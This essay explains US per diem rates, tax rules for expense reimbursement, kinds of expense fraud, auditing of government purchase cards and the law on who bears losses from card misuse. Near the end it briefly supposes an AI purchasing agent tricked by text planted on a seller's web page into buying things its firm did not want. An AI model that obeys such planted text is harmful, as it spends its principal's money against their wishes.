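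A federal employee receives 75% of the meal allowance on the first and last days of a trip. For a three-day trip at the standard rate, she gets $51, $68 and $51, or $170 in total. If her hotel costs $95 a night for two nights, she also gets $190 plus the lodging tax. She can keep any meal allowance she doesn't spend, but GSA's *Frequently asked questions, per diem* rules out "mixing and matching", so she can't put the $36 left under the lodging cap toward meals.

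GSA sets each lodging cap 5% below the average daily rate, a hotel industry measure equal to room revenue divided by the number of rooms rented. If a group of hotels rents 1,000 rooms for $120,000, the average is $120 and the cap is $114. GSA uses data from mid-range hotels with fire-safety certification in places where federal employees travel, normally for the previous April to March. It also sets seasonal caps where prices differ by at least 15% for two months or more. A difference of 10% to 14% is enough if the hotels are at least 70% full.

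Even this careful formula fits some places much better than others. Engine, a business travel platform, compared the new caps with a year of hotel rates from its searches. *New lodging per diem rates for work travel are out*, on Boston 25 News, reports that 96% of rates in Aurora, Colorado, fit under the cap, against 67% in neighbouring Denver, which has the same $203 cap. In New York, only 38% fit, although the cap averages $291. Frisco, a Dallas suburb, gets the standard $113 cap while Dallas gets $184, and only 32% of Frisco's rates fit. Engine counted rates on offer, not rooms booked, so the figures don't show how often travellers had to exceed a cap.

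When a traveller can't find a room within the cap, her agency may approve up to 300% of that cap, or $339 in a standard area. Somebody then has to judge whether cheaper rooms were unavailable.

### What US tax law requires

Many private firms also use GSA's rates, partly for tax reasons. *Reimbursements and other expense allowance arrangements*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets three conditions for untaxed reimbursement. The payments must cover only business expenses, and the employee must substantiate those expenses to the firm and return any excess. If an arrangement fails any of the three conditions, the whole payment counts as wages.

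The employee also has to act within a reasonable time. The regulation accepts an advance made within 30 days of the expense, proof submitted within 60 days after it, and repayment of any excess within 120 days.

If the repayment condition were applied strictly, a per diem would give travellers no incentive to spend less, since one who spent $50 of an $80 allowance would have to return the other $30. The regulation therefore lets her keep the excess for days she travelled, if the firm reasonably expected the rate not to exceed her costs. Thomson Reuters' *IRS announces special per diem rates for travel away from home* explains that employers can accept allowances up to the federal rate without proof of the amount spent. The employee must still show the time, place and business purpose of the trip.

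If a firm pays $80 a day for meals where the federal rate is $68 a day, and relies on that rate instead of receipts, the extra $12 counts as wages. A firm also can't avoid tax by relabelling part of an employee's pay. In one of the regulation's examples, an employer pays engineers $200 a day whether or not they travel, and on travel days calls $50 of it reimbursement, but the whole $200 is still taxable.

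### The prudent person

Organisations that spend federal grants face a broader test for their costs. Under section 200.404 of title 2 (eCFR, *Reasonable costs*), a cost is reasonable if it doesn't exceed what "a prudent person would incur" in the circumstances at the time of the decision.

Take a university researcher who books a $260 room on a grant because a storm has filled the cheaper hotels. A reviewer has to consider five things:

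- whether organisations like hers ordinarily need such a cost to do the work
- whether she followed sound business practice, the law and the terms of the grant, and dealt with the hotel at arm's length
- what comparable rooms cost in the area
- whether she acted prudently, given her responsibilities to the university, its students, the public and the government
- whether she departed from the university's written policy.

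Her choice is judged as of the time she made it, which protects her from hindsight. If a guest cancels at midnight and a $120 room becomes free, her earlier choice was still reasonable. If her brother owns the hotel, the second point is a problem even if the price is fair.

Lawyers call a cap a rule and reasonableness a standard. A firm can decide in advance what a rule allows, but somebody has to apply a standard case by case, which takes more work. If a reviewer whose time costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes for each hotel bill, judging 1,000 bills costs $10,000. Software can check the same bills against a cap for almost nothing, and if 50 travellers request exceptions, judging those costs $500. Reviewing every bill is therefore worthwhile only if it saves at least $9,500 more than using the cap would, or $9.50 a bill.

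It might save that much because a cap, like any dollar limit, ignores context. A $113 cap favours a $100 room plus a $40 taxi ride over a $130 room beside the meeting, even though the $130 room is $10 cheaper overall.

A reasonableness test is riskier for the traveller. If the reviewer rejects her $260 room, she pays for it herself, and two reviewers may treat the same bill differently. The federal hotel system is a sensible compromise, with a cap for ordinary nights and a person to judge the exceptions.

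### Whether ceilings become targets

A cap becomes a target if people who would have spent less raise their spending toward it. The bunching method used for purchase thresholds could test this for hotels. The standard cap rose from $110 to $113, so a researcher could check whether a cluster of claims at $110 moved to $113. She would also need to study hotel prices, because a hotel that knows the cap can set its government rate to match.

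There is better evidence about whole budgets. An office whose unspent money expires at the end of the year is like the traveller with a cap, because it gains nothing by spending less. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied the effect on US federal procurement. They argue that offices hold money back early in the year in case an urgent need arises and, if none does, rush to spend the reserve on things they value less.

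Liebman and Mahoney found, using data on nearly all federal contracts, that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That puts the last week at nearly 9% of annual spending, against about 2% if spending were even.

To test whether the year-end surge was wasteful, the economists used a second dataset that tracked the quality of $130 billion of information technology projects. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to rate below the central value on the quality scale. It is therefore unlikely that the whole surge came from offices harmlessly waiting until they knew what they needed, although technology projects may suffer more from haste than, say, furniture orders.

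One federal agency could carry unspent technology funds into the next year, and it showed no year-end spike in technology spending and no drop in quality. The theory predicts this, but the agency might differ from others in many ways, including how well it manages projects. In the economists' model, letting agencies keep unspent funds produced welfare gains of up to 13%, and more limited versions of the policy achieved much of that. The figure depends on the model's assumptions.

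Rollover lets an office keep what it saves, much as the thrifty traveller keeps the $30, except that the office must still spend the money on its work. For this to encourage saving, the office has to believe that it will get the money. According to Chicago Booth, the economists suggest that Congress shouldn't take rolled-over funds for other purposes or cut later budgets to match. They acknowledge that Congress would lose some control over spending and that officials might put off decisions.

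The contracts in the study are generally much larger than card purchases, but cardholders can face the same deadline. The Agriculture Department cardholder who bought a Land Cruiser with convenience checks was helping an office use up money before the year ended.

### What a receipt proves

A receipt is evidence of a sale but usually gives little information about its purpose. Under *Publication 463*, the US Internal Revenue Service's guide to travel expenses, a restaurant receipt is enough if it shows the restaurant's name and location, the number of people served, the date and the amount. A hotel receipt must show the dates of the stay and list lodging, meals and phone calls separately.

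The employee normally states the business purpose in writing, unless it is obvious from her work. A cancelled check proves payment, but the IRS notes that it doesn't by itself show that the expense was for business.

The IRS doesn't require receipts for most expenses under $75, except lodging, and GSA has a similar rule for federal travellers. This saves a lot of paperwork, but an employee who invents one $70 taxi ride a month takes $840 a year without forging a receipt. A firm can ask for receipts below $75 or check a sample of small claims against travel dates.

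### Four kinds of false claim

Fraud examiners usually sort false expense claims into four types, and each calls for different evidence.

| Type | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mischaracterised | A family dinner submitted as a client dinner | The employee's calendar, or a question to the client |
| Inflated | A $50 restaurant bill altered to $80 | The card statement or the restaurant's own record |
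| Invented | A taxi ride that never happened | The taxi company's records or the dates of the trip |
| Claimed twice | A hotel bill paid by company card, then claimed as a personal expense | A search across card charges and expense claims |

A mischaracterised claim is often the hardest to catch, because the receipt is genuine and the amount is correct. A computer can find duplicate claims more easily than a reviewer, who may see the second copy months after the first. Two colleagues who ate together can also each claim the whole bill, so the search has to compare claims across employees.

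The way a firm reimburses travel affects which frauds are profitable. If it reimburses actual meal costs up to $80 a day, an employee who spent $50 can gain $30 by altering her receipt to show $80. If it pays a fixed allowance of $80 a day, she keeps the $30 anyway and has no reason to alter the receipt, but she could still gain $80 by claiming an extra day of travel. A firm that pays per diems therefore needs reliable evidence of travel dates more than it needs restaurant bills.

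### Receipts made with AI

Forging a receipt once took some skill with image-editing software, or at least a pad of blank receipts. An image generator can now produce a plausible photograph of a creased restaurant bill from a short description of the date, dishes and total, so inflated and invented claims take less effort. An employee can also make a second, different-looking receipt for a meal she has already claimed, which may get past software that searches for duplicate images. Image generators make the least difference to mischaracterised claims, because the employee already has a genuine receipt.

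A forged receipt is most useful when the employee says she paid with her own money, because the firm has no payment record of its own. With a company card, a forged receipt can't change the amount the bank reports, but it can still disguise what she bought, for instance by listing a monitor instead of a games console at the same price.

A clean, realistic image of a receipt is now weak evidence that a sale took place, so firms may turn to software that looks for signs of AI generation. Vendors' counts of the fakes they detect can include genuine receipts and leave out fakes that the software missed. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 10,000 receipts are fake. The software catches 80% of the fakes, or 40, and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine receipts, or about 100. Fewer than 30% of the roughly 140 flagged receipts are fake, and the software misses ten fakes.

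The count can also rise without more forgery if the vendor gains customers or improves its software. An independent estimate would require checking a random sample of receipts against the merchants' sales records, which is slow, and a small restaurant may not answer.

A firm can avoid part of the problem by relying less on receipts. If employees charge hotels to a company card and receive a fixed allowance for meals, they gain nothing by forging a dinner bill.

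## Continuous auditing of card transactions

A firm that stops collecting dinner receipts still has to check its other card charges. Traditionally, auditors closely examined the purchases on a sample of old statements. If 50 of 10,000 purchases are bad, a random sample of 100 purchases has about a 60% chance of missing them all. Any bad purchase the sample does include may be a year old, and the cardholder may have left the firm.

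In continuous auditing, a computer tests every transaction soon after it posts to the account, and people examine the ones that look wrong. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early version in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), based on work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Their software compared figures from AT&T's billing system with expected values and alerted auditors to large differences. When managers run such tests themselves, accountants usually call the practice continuous monitoring.

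*U.S. Postal Service's High-Risk Purchase Card Transactions* (2017), a report by the Postal Service's inspector general, describes something close to continuous auditing. In 2017, an accounts office received the bank's transactions daily, reviewed every purchase above $10,000 and checked four randomly chosen purchases a day. From April, another office audited selected purchases every week. By mid-July it had audited 3,175 purchases and found 30% of them non-compliant. It suspended 917 cards and reactivated 427 of them after the cardholders fixed the problems, for instance by supplying missing documents.

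### From the bank's file to a flagged charge

The bank's file has the amounts, dates and merchants. To test anything else, the firm has to join that file to other records. A personnel file shows who holds each card and when employees leave, and a vendor file lists approved suppliers and their addresses. Each test compares some of these fields and will flag some innocent purchases.

| Test | Files it needs | An innocent explanation |
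|---|---|---|
| Barred merchant category | Bank | A manager approved an exception |
| Weekend or holiday purchase | Bank, plus a calendar | A pipe burst on Sunday |
| Same card, merchant and amount twice in a week | Bank | Two new colleagues each needed a $300 monitor |
| Charge after the cardholder left | Bank and personnel | The merchant collected a payment that the bank had approved earlier |
| Supplier and employee share an address | Vendor and personnel | The firm knowingly hired an employee's spouse |

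Auditors usually add a test for split purchases and adapt the tests to the organisation. For example, post offices operate at weekends, so USPS OIG tested for purchases made on holidays, not weekends.

These tests flag far more purchases than auditors can examine, so auditors rank the results. USPS OIG gave more weight to a purchase that failed several tests, sorted purchases of equal weight by amount, and kept the top quarter. Under that method, a $10 purchase that fails two tests can outrank a $9,000 purchase that fails one.

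A test can also fail because the data is wrong. Federal buyers are generally exempt from state sales tax, so a tax payment is worth checking. USDA OIG's *CIGIE Purchase Card Initiative*, an audit at the Department of Agriculture, compared the bank's tax data with the invoices for 100 high-risk purchases. The bank's data showed tax on ten purchases, but only four of the ten invoices included any. Three other invoices included tax that was missing from the bank's data. Merchants pay lower card fees if they report sales tax, and the auditors suspected that some entered a figure just to get the discount.

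### Statistical tests

Rules find only the patterns that somebody thought to write down. Statistical tests can find other oddities by comparing purchases with what is normal.

One of these tests uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many sets of figures that range from very small to very large. The expected share of figures beginning with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

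Benford's law predicts that about 30.1% of purchase amounts will begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Suppose an office with a $5,000 limit makes 1,000 purchases, and 160 of the amounts begin with 4. The law predicts 97, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. Staff may be splitting large orders into charges of about $4,900 to stay under the limit, or the office may have 60 software subscriptions at $45 each.

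Benford's law often fits card data poorly, because spending limits cut off the large amounts and the same prices recur. Comparing an office's digit frequencies with its own past or with similar offices is safer. Even then, the test can only flag a group of purchases, and a person has to find the bad ones.

An outlier score can pick out a single charge. A simple version is

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

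where *x* is the amount, *m* is the cardholder's average and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much her purchases usually vary. If her average is $100 and the standard deviation is $40, a $300 monitor scores 5 and a $120 coat scores 0.5. With a cut-off of 3, the software flags the monitor and lets the coat through.

The result also depends on the comparison group. The postmaster who subscribed to dating services charged nothing else to his card, so those charges looked normal against his own history. A comparison with the merchants other postmasters used would have exposed them at once.

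### Why most flags are false alarms

A test that sounds fairly accurate can still be wrong about most of the transactions it flags. If 50 of 10,000 transactions are bad, a test that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 40 bad transactions and about 498 good ones, so only about 7% of its flags will be right. It will also miss ten bad transactions.

In general, if a share *b* of purchases is bad, and the test flags a share *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones, the proportion of correct flags is

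*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Good purchases vastly outnumber bad ones, so reducing *f* improves this proportion much more than raising *s* does.

| Bad purchases caught | Good purchases flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| 100% | 5% | 50 | 498 | 9% |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 64% | 0.25% | 32 | 25 | 56% |

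The last row assumes that staff review a purchase only if it fails two such tests, and that the tests make their mistakes independently. More than half the flags are now correct, but the firm misses 18 bad purchases instead of ten. Real tests often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. For instance, a legitimate emergency repair on a Sunday may have both an unusual date and an unusual amount.

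A test can be worthwhile even when most of its flags are wrong. If each flag takes ten minutes to review and a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, reviewing the original 538 flags costs $5,380. If the 40 bad purchases average $300 and the firm recovers all the money, it gets back $12,000. If they average $100, it gets back $4,000 and loses money overall, unless the reviews also deter bad purchases. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 13 flags out of 14 may also stop reading them carefully.

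Some kinds of misuse are much rarer than 50 in 10,000. TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, reported that the IRS confirmed six cases of purchasing card misuse in the half-year to March 2018. The purchases totalled $317 and included a seat cushion and sanitising wipes. Auditors found two more cases, worth $216. If only two purchases in 10,000 are bad, the test that catches 80% of bad purchases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones produces more than 300 false alarms for each correct alarm.

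The IRS also found 37 transactions, worth more than $60,000, that broke federal card guidance. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends partly on whether the firm is looking for theft or for any broken rule.

### What 20 inspectors general found

CIGIE's *Report on the Government Purchase Card Initiative* (2018) describes the largest joint test of these methods on US purchasing cards. Twenty members of CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, analysed their agencies' data on 1.8 million purchases, worth $941 million, from October 2016 to March 2017. The tests flagged about 562,000 purchases, nearly a third of the total. The inspectors general then examined a random sample of 1,255 high-risk purchases.

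The reviewers found that 501 of the 1,255 purchases, or 40%, broke a law or regulation. *Multi-Agency Review Finds No Examples of Fraudulent Use of Government Charge Cards* (Government Executive, 2018) reports that none involved illegal activity. It also says that the reviewers found no "improper" purchases, but all 501 were improper as GAO uses the word.

The results varied a lot between agencies. The Department of Agriculture's tests flagged 80,529 of about 420,000 purchases and ranked 20,133 of them as high-risk. USDA OIG sampled 100 of these and found problems with 58. The Postal Service's tests flagged 102,191 of 325,999 purchases, and USPS OIG found problems with 19 of its sample of 100.

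Applying the 40% to all the flagged purchases would be wrong. Agriculture accounted for nearly a quarter of the 1.8 million purchases but only 8% of the sample, so the combined figure gives smaller agencies too much weight. Applying it to unflagged purchases would be worse, since the sample included none of them.

Leaving out unflagged purchases also makes it impossible to tell how well the tests worked. If auditors had found problems with 40% of those purchases too, the flags would have been useless. This is plausible, since GAO's random sample from 2005 and 2006 had a similar failure rate, though GAO was checking different things.

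All 19 failures at the Postal Service were missing purchase requests or records, which none of the seven tests checked for. Many of Agriculture's problems were also found only because a person checked. In 34 of the 100 purchases, the cardholder bought from another seller even though a required supplier had the goods. One cardholder paid $64.49 for batteries that the required supplier sold for $11.42. An auditor had to look up that lower price, although a test can flag the seller.

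Finding no fraud in 1,255 high-risk purchases is reassuring but doesn't rule it out. If the true fraud rate is *q*, the chance that a simple random sample of *n* purchases contains no fraud is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*, or 0.24% here. If the 1,255 purchases are treated as one such sample, the result is compatible with up to about 24 frauds in every 10,000 high-risk purchases. This estimate also assumes that the auditors would have recognised any fraud from its paperwork.

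The project also left out most federal card spending. Cardholders across the government made more than 20 million purchases in fiscal 2016, so the project's 1.8 million was less than a fifth of the usual number for six months. The inspectors general who signed up included those of two defence intelligence agencies, but not those of the Defense Department as a whole or Veterans Affairs.

### The Defense Department's transaction-mining system

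The Defense Department has a permanent system of this kind for its travel cards, which were used for 24.3 million transactions worth $6.4 billion in fiscal 2023. Citi issues the cards, and Visa supplies the software, which applies the department's rules to every transaction and lets card coordinators open a case on any suspicious charge, research it and record the outcome. *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025), by the department's inspector general, examined how well the system worked.

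Coordinators and programme managers opened 22,518 cases on individually billed cards that year, or about one for every 1,080 transactions. They judged 18,061 of the charges valid and another 220 valid apart from an administrative slip. They classed 2,823 as misuse, which the department defines as an unintentional violation, 342 as abuse, which it defines as an intentional one, and 86 as potential fraud. The remaining 986 cases were unfinished at the start of 2024.

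About 15% of the completed cases therefore revealed a violation, twice the proportion in the worked example. But people chose which cases to open, so the proportion among all the transactions the software flagged could be quite different. The violations totaled about $274,000, and the potential frauds averaged only $96 each.

The unreviewed amounts were much larger. DoD OIG found 7,805 unreviewed transactions, worth about $388,000, at merchants known to be high-risk, including casino cash machines. Another 3,246 were at bars on holidays and the days of major sporting events. A further 3.9 million transactions, worth $1.2 billion, went unreviewed because the coordinators responsible for them had no active accounts on the system. Surveys of fraud examiners associate monitoring with lower losses, but software can't reduce losses if nobody examines the charges.

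In the worst case, an airman withdrew more than $10,500 at two Maryland casinos between April and August 2023. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the bank refused nine more attempts, worth $3,500, because he had reached his card's limit. The Air Force's programme manager contacted his commander a year after the withdrawals began. The spending limit was a crude preventive control, but it stopped him long before the detective control did.

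DoD OIG also found that the office in charge of the travel cards didn't analyse the results of completed cases, which it could have used to improve the rules. If one rule produced 1,000 cases but only two violations, the office could narrow it and free the coordinators for other work. The office had left overlapping rules in place and hadn't entered the dates of holidays in the system.

The inspector general's second *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (DODIG-2026-015), published in November 2025, reached a similar conclusion about the Citi system that the department uses to manage more than two million travel card accounts. It found that officials were not using policies, procedures and data systems effectively to identify misuse, abuse or fraud. The office in charge had given managers and coordinators too little guidance and training, and Citi had not provided the working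 audit trail report that its contract required.

DoD OIG says these failings put $6.4 billion "at risk". GSA's *DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025) confirms that this was the travel card programme's entire spending for fiscal 2023, so it isn't an estimate of losses.

The department has since tightened supervision of the coordinators, who must run certain reports every month, including one on declined charges. Under a March 2026 rule change, programme managers must monitor whether coordinators use these reports, according to the Defense Travel Management Office's *Executing a Successful GTCC Program* (2026). This monitoring addresses unused data more directly than a new test would, though a coordinator could still run a report and ignore it.

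### Machine learning and the shortage of labels

A machine-learning model can learn tests from past transactions that people have labelled good or bad. Much of the research on card fraud uses a public dataset from researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, which covers two days of European card payments in September 2013. Of its 284,807 transactions, 492 (0.17%) are labelled fraudulent.

A model that never flagged anything would classify about 99.8% of those transactions correctly, so accuracy is a useless measure here. If a model caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 5% of the good payments, fewer than 3% of its flags would be right. For more than half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one good payment in 1,000.

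Good results on that dataset wouldn't show that a model can catch employees who misuse their cards, because the frauds in it are payments that the cardholder didn't authorise. An employee who buys herself a coat is the authorised cardholder, and she may be buying it at a shop she visits every week. Published error rates for this kind of misuse are much harder to find, probably because few organisations have enough confirmed cases or want to release them.

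A model trained on the Defense Department's 21,532 completed cases would learn little about the misuse that coordinators overlooked, because they labelled only the charges they had decided to investigate. It would also learn their mistakes, such as accepting a false explanation.

Choosing purchases at random avoids the selection problem, provided somebody investigates them properly. The Postal Service's four random purchases a day add up to 1,460 a year. A sample of that size would estimate the rate of paperwork failures to within about two percentage points if a fifth of purchases had them. But if one purchase in 1,000 were fraudulent, the sample would contain only one or two frauds, far too few to train a model.

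## Who bears the loss from misuse

When a reviewer finds that an employee has bought herself $300 headphones on the firm's card, the firm still has to decide how to punish her and how to get its money back. The earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *L* > *g*, assumes that discovery always leads to a penalty. In practice managers sometimes find misuse and do nothing. If *q* is the chance that they act on what they find, a purely self-interested employee holds back when

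*p* × *q* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose reviewers catch one such purchase in twenty, and managers always make the employee repay it but do nothing more. *L* is then $300 and her expected loss is $15, so she still gains by buying the headphones. Repayment alone deters her only if she is certain to be caught. Deterrence requires a loss of $6,000, so she must also face other losses worth $5,700, such as a missed promotion or the loss of her job. If managers act on only half the cases they find, the total must be $12,000. A firm that ignores half its known cases can therefore double the deterrent by acting on all of them, without hiring more reviewers.

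### What happens to employees who misuse cards

GAO's 2008 audit describes very different outcomes for cardholders. A Forest Service purchasing agent who embezzled $642,000 was sentenced to 21 months in prison and ordered to repay it all. An Interior Department employee who took more than 100 improper cash advances, totalling about $24,300, resigned before the department could impose discipline, and the bank pursued the employee for the money. At the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau, a cardholder who had charged $280 of conference meals repaid the money more than two years after the first charge, received a counselling letter and gave up his card. A postmaster who used a card to subscribe to dating services faced no discipline for the misuse.

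These cases show that *q* is less than one even when the facts are clear. GAO chose them as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often penalties follow misuse.

GAO also wanted the people who should have noticed bad charges to bear some of the cost. It recommended that cardholders, approving officials or both repay any unauthorised or erroneous charge that nobody had disputed with the bank. An official who told a cardholder to buy him a personal item would have to repay that too. OMB agreed. Congress included a similar rule for the Defense Department in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2009. The rule, reproduced in Wifcon's *Management of Purchase Cards*, calls for reimbursement "in appropriate cases".

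Financial liability gives an approving official a strong reason to read the statements, but the official can end up owing far too much for the job involved. The Forest Service never recovered $76,000 of its subcontractor's tyre charges. Few people would agree to review a colleague's card in their spare time if one lapse could cost them that much. Capping what the official owes would probably work better, because careless approval would still be expensive.

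### The 2012 Act and its violation reports

The US *Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012* requires civilian agencies to try to recover the cost of any illegal, improper or erroneous purchase, if necessary from the employee's salary. Agencies must also set penalties for misuse, including dismissal "as appropriate". "Erroneous" covers honest mistakes, but the Act lets each agency choose a suitable penalty. The Defense Department has similar rules.

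Inspectors general must periodically assess the risk of misuse and audit transactions as necessary. If an agency spends more than $10 million a year on purchasing cards, its head and its inspector general must also send OMB a joint report twice a year. The report summarises each confirmed violation and the action the agency took.

In principle these reports would reveal *q*, but some recent ones contain hardly any cases. Scott (2026), an assistant inspector general at the Commerce Department, told OMB that the department had reported one pending violation for fiscal 2025, when it spent $145.6 million through purchasing cards. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no violations for the six months to March 2026, and its inspector general's office had received no allegations of misuse.

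A count near zero is weak evidence about either misuse or punishment. Employees at both agencies may have behaved well, but an agency that rarely investigates will also have few confirmed violations to report. The 20 inspectors general who tested high-risk purchases found broken rules in 40% of their sample. Most of that rule-breaking wouldn't appear in reports like Commerce's, which cover completed reviews of fraud or abuse that caused a loss.

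### Who owes the bank

The card agreement determines who initially has to pay for an improper purchase. The organisation owes the bank on a corporate-liability card, such as a federal purchasing card, while the employee owes it on an individual-liability card, such as the usual federal travel card. Some commercial agreements make both liable, so the bank can pursue the firm if the employee doesn't pay.

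If the headphones were charged to a corporate-liability card, the firm has to pay the bank and then recover the $300 from the employee. That may be difficult if she has resigned or if state law restricts deductions from her wages.

Individual liability moves some of the risk to the bank, which loses money if the employee can't pay. The 2012 Act therefore requires a creditworthiness check before an employee gets an individually billed travel card. An applicant with no credit history can still receive a restricted card, such as a prepaid one.

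Individual liability doesn't stop an employee from describing the headphones as office equipment and claiming the money back. It also means honest employees may have to cover the firm's costs themselves if the firm reimburses them late.

### Insurance against employee misuse

Many issuers of corporate-liability cards include insurance against misuse by employees, often called a "liability waiver". Visa and Mastercard both have such programmes, and cover of up to $100,000 per cardholder is common.

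Terms vary, but to claim on the insurance the firm usually has to dismiss the employee, cancel her card promptly and file by a deadline. The insurance normally covers only charges that brought the firm no benefit and were made within a limited period around her dismissal. The usual policy would therefore exclude most of a six-year fraud like the Forest Service agent's.

The dismissal condition helps deter large thefts, because a firm can't collect the money if it lets the employee off with a warning. But it makes the insurance nearly useless for a loss like $300 headphones, since replacing an employee costs far more than the claim is worth.

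### When a firm can refuse to pay

US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, for business cards as well as consumer ones. *Comment for 1026.12* (2018), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on the rules, counts a corporation as the cardholder when the issuer has given it the card. If a stranger orders goods online using only the card's number and other details printed on it, the issuer can't charge the cardholder even the $50.

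Misuse by a firm's own employee may not count as unauthorised, because a charge is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. An employee has actual authority to buy a monitor if her manager told her to buy one, and implied authority to pay for delivery if she can reasonably infer that he would want her to. She has apparent authority if the firm's words or conduct lead the seller to reasonably believe that the firm consents to the purchase. The firm is then bound even if it privately told her not to buy.

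The pilot in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc* (Newman, 1991) had a card for buying fuel for a company's leased jet. A company officer testified that he had told the pilot to use it only for flights that benefited the company. The pilot also charged about $89,000 in connection with charter flights for other clients, although another firm had agreed to pay for the fuel on those flights. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the company owed the full amount. The fuel sellers saw the plane's usual pilot using its usual card and had no reason to ask who the passengers were.

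The company argued that the $50 limit should apply once the issuer knew of the restriction on the pilot. Judge Newman replied that an issuer couldn't be expected to pass such restrictions on to every merchant, and that the company could have taken the card back or cancelled it. Issuers can now enforce some restrictions themselves by declining the charge, so a restriction in the card's settings protects a firm much better than the same restriction in an email to the cardholder.

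### Two firms that didn't read their statements

The employees in the next two cases obtained their cards without permission, so their firms had a stronger argument for refusing to pay.

In *Minskoff v. American Express Travel Related Services Company Inc* (Mahoney, 1996), an assistant at a New York property firm secretly applied for an extra card on its corporate account in March 1992 and later obtained a platinum card in the same way. She charged more than $300,000 to the two cards and paid the bills with forged checks drawn on the accounts of the firm and its president. American Express sent at least 28 statements that listed her as a cardholder and itemised her charges. Her job included screening the president's mail and reviewing the card statements, and nobody else at the firm noticed the payments until a bank asked about a $41,000 check in November 1993.

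The firm and its president sued to recover $276,334. The Second Circuit held that they hadn't given the assistant apparent authority to obtain the cards, but that their failure to examine the statements gave her apparent authority to keep using them. For each card, American Express had to bear the fraudulent charges made until the cardholder had had a reasonable time to examine the first statement showing any. The firm and its president had to bear the rest. Judge Mahoney reasoned that a cardholder is better placed than the issuer to know whether a charge is legitimate, and that without this rule, a cardholder could ignore its statements indefinitely and still owe only $50.

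The appeals court in Washington, D.C. took a narrower view in *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel–Related Services Co., Inc* (Rogers, 2004). An accounting manager had American Express add her to her firm's account without the firm's knowledge. Over ten months she charged $133,255 in personal purchases, including clothing, jewellery and travel, and paid the bills with company checks. Again, the statements listing her charges went to the firm, where she was the person responsible for reviewing them.

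The court held that failing to read a statement doesn't by itself create apparent authority, because as far as the issuer can tell, silence might only mean that the statement never arrived. But the firm had repeatedly paid the charges after receiving notice of them, and at some point this gave American Express good reason to think that the firm approved them. The court sent the case back to determine when that happened. The firm was sure to recover at least $21,749, the charges from the first two months, or about 16% of the total.

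The two rulings differ most for a firm that neither reads its statements nor pays them. A firm that pays its bill every month without checking it will probably bear most of the loss from a long fraud under either ruling. A firm whose bank pays the card bill automatically might be an exception, because Judge Rogers distinguished payment without notice from the payments in the case before the court. The Second Circuit has since reaffirmed its own rule in *Carrier v. Citibank*.

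*Azur v. Chase Bank, USA, National Ass'n* (Fisher, 2010) added another obstacle to getting money back. An executive's assistant took more than $1 million in cash advances over seven years, typically withdrawing money twice a day. Chase's fraud software raised three alerts, and after two of them somebody phoned back and verified the account activity. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states preferred the reasoning in *DBI*. It also held that the $50 limit restricts what an issuer can demand but gives a cardholder no right to a refund of money already paid. A firm in those states therefore has a much better chance of avoiding a loss if it disputes a charge before paying the bill.

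In all three frauds, the employee who made the charges also handled the statements. Judge Rogers traced the architects' troubles to their failure to separate approval from payment. The fraud continued because of that failure, and the firm later lost most of its legal claim for the same reason.

### The rule for ten or more cards

Larger firms may have agreed to give up the $50 limit. Under the U.S. Code, an organisation that provides cards from one issuer to ten or more employees can agree with that issuer to different terms for unauthorised use. Suppose a thief steals an employee's card and spends $20,000 before anyone reports it. A firm with three cards would owe at most $50, but a firm with twelve might have agreed to pay the whole amount.

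The agreement can't pass that loss on to the employee, who keeps the ordinary protection against a thief's charges. CFPB notes that this protection doesn't cover her own misuse. If she bought the headphones herself, the federal rule sets no limit on what she may owe.

### Contracts made by software

Whether a purchase binds the firm is a separate question from whether the firm can dispute the card charge. For purchases made by software, most states settle whether the firm is bound through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. An electronic agent can form a contract even if no person knew what it was doing or read the terms. A firm therefore can't cancel an order for 100 monitors merely because no employee saw it.

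Under the drafters' commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Act lets a person avoid being bound by some mistakes made when dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. That provision protects only individuals, so a firm whose software makes the same mistake on a seller's automated website has to rely on the general law of mistake.

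No leading US court or regulatory ruling seems to have settled who pays when an AI agent buys something its firm didn't want, though a minor one may have gone unnoticed. The closest well-known case is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal held a cryptocurrency exchange liable for reversing trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court asked what their programmer had known when he wrote the code. That test would be hard to apply to a language model, whose developers don't write out its decisions in advance.

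A US court might treat an AI agent like the pilot in *Towers*, because the firm gave it the card and a seller would usually have no way of knowing the agent's instructions. The firm would have a better argument if a seller had tricked the agent with text planted on a web page, because unauthorised use includes transactions initiated through fraud. Misuse insurance that requires the firm to dismiss the employee responsible might not help in either case, because there may be no such employee.

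## What audits of US government purchase cards found

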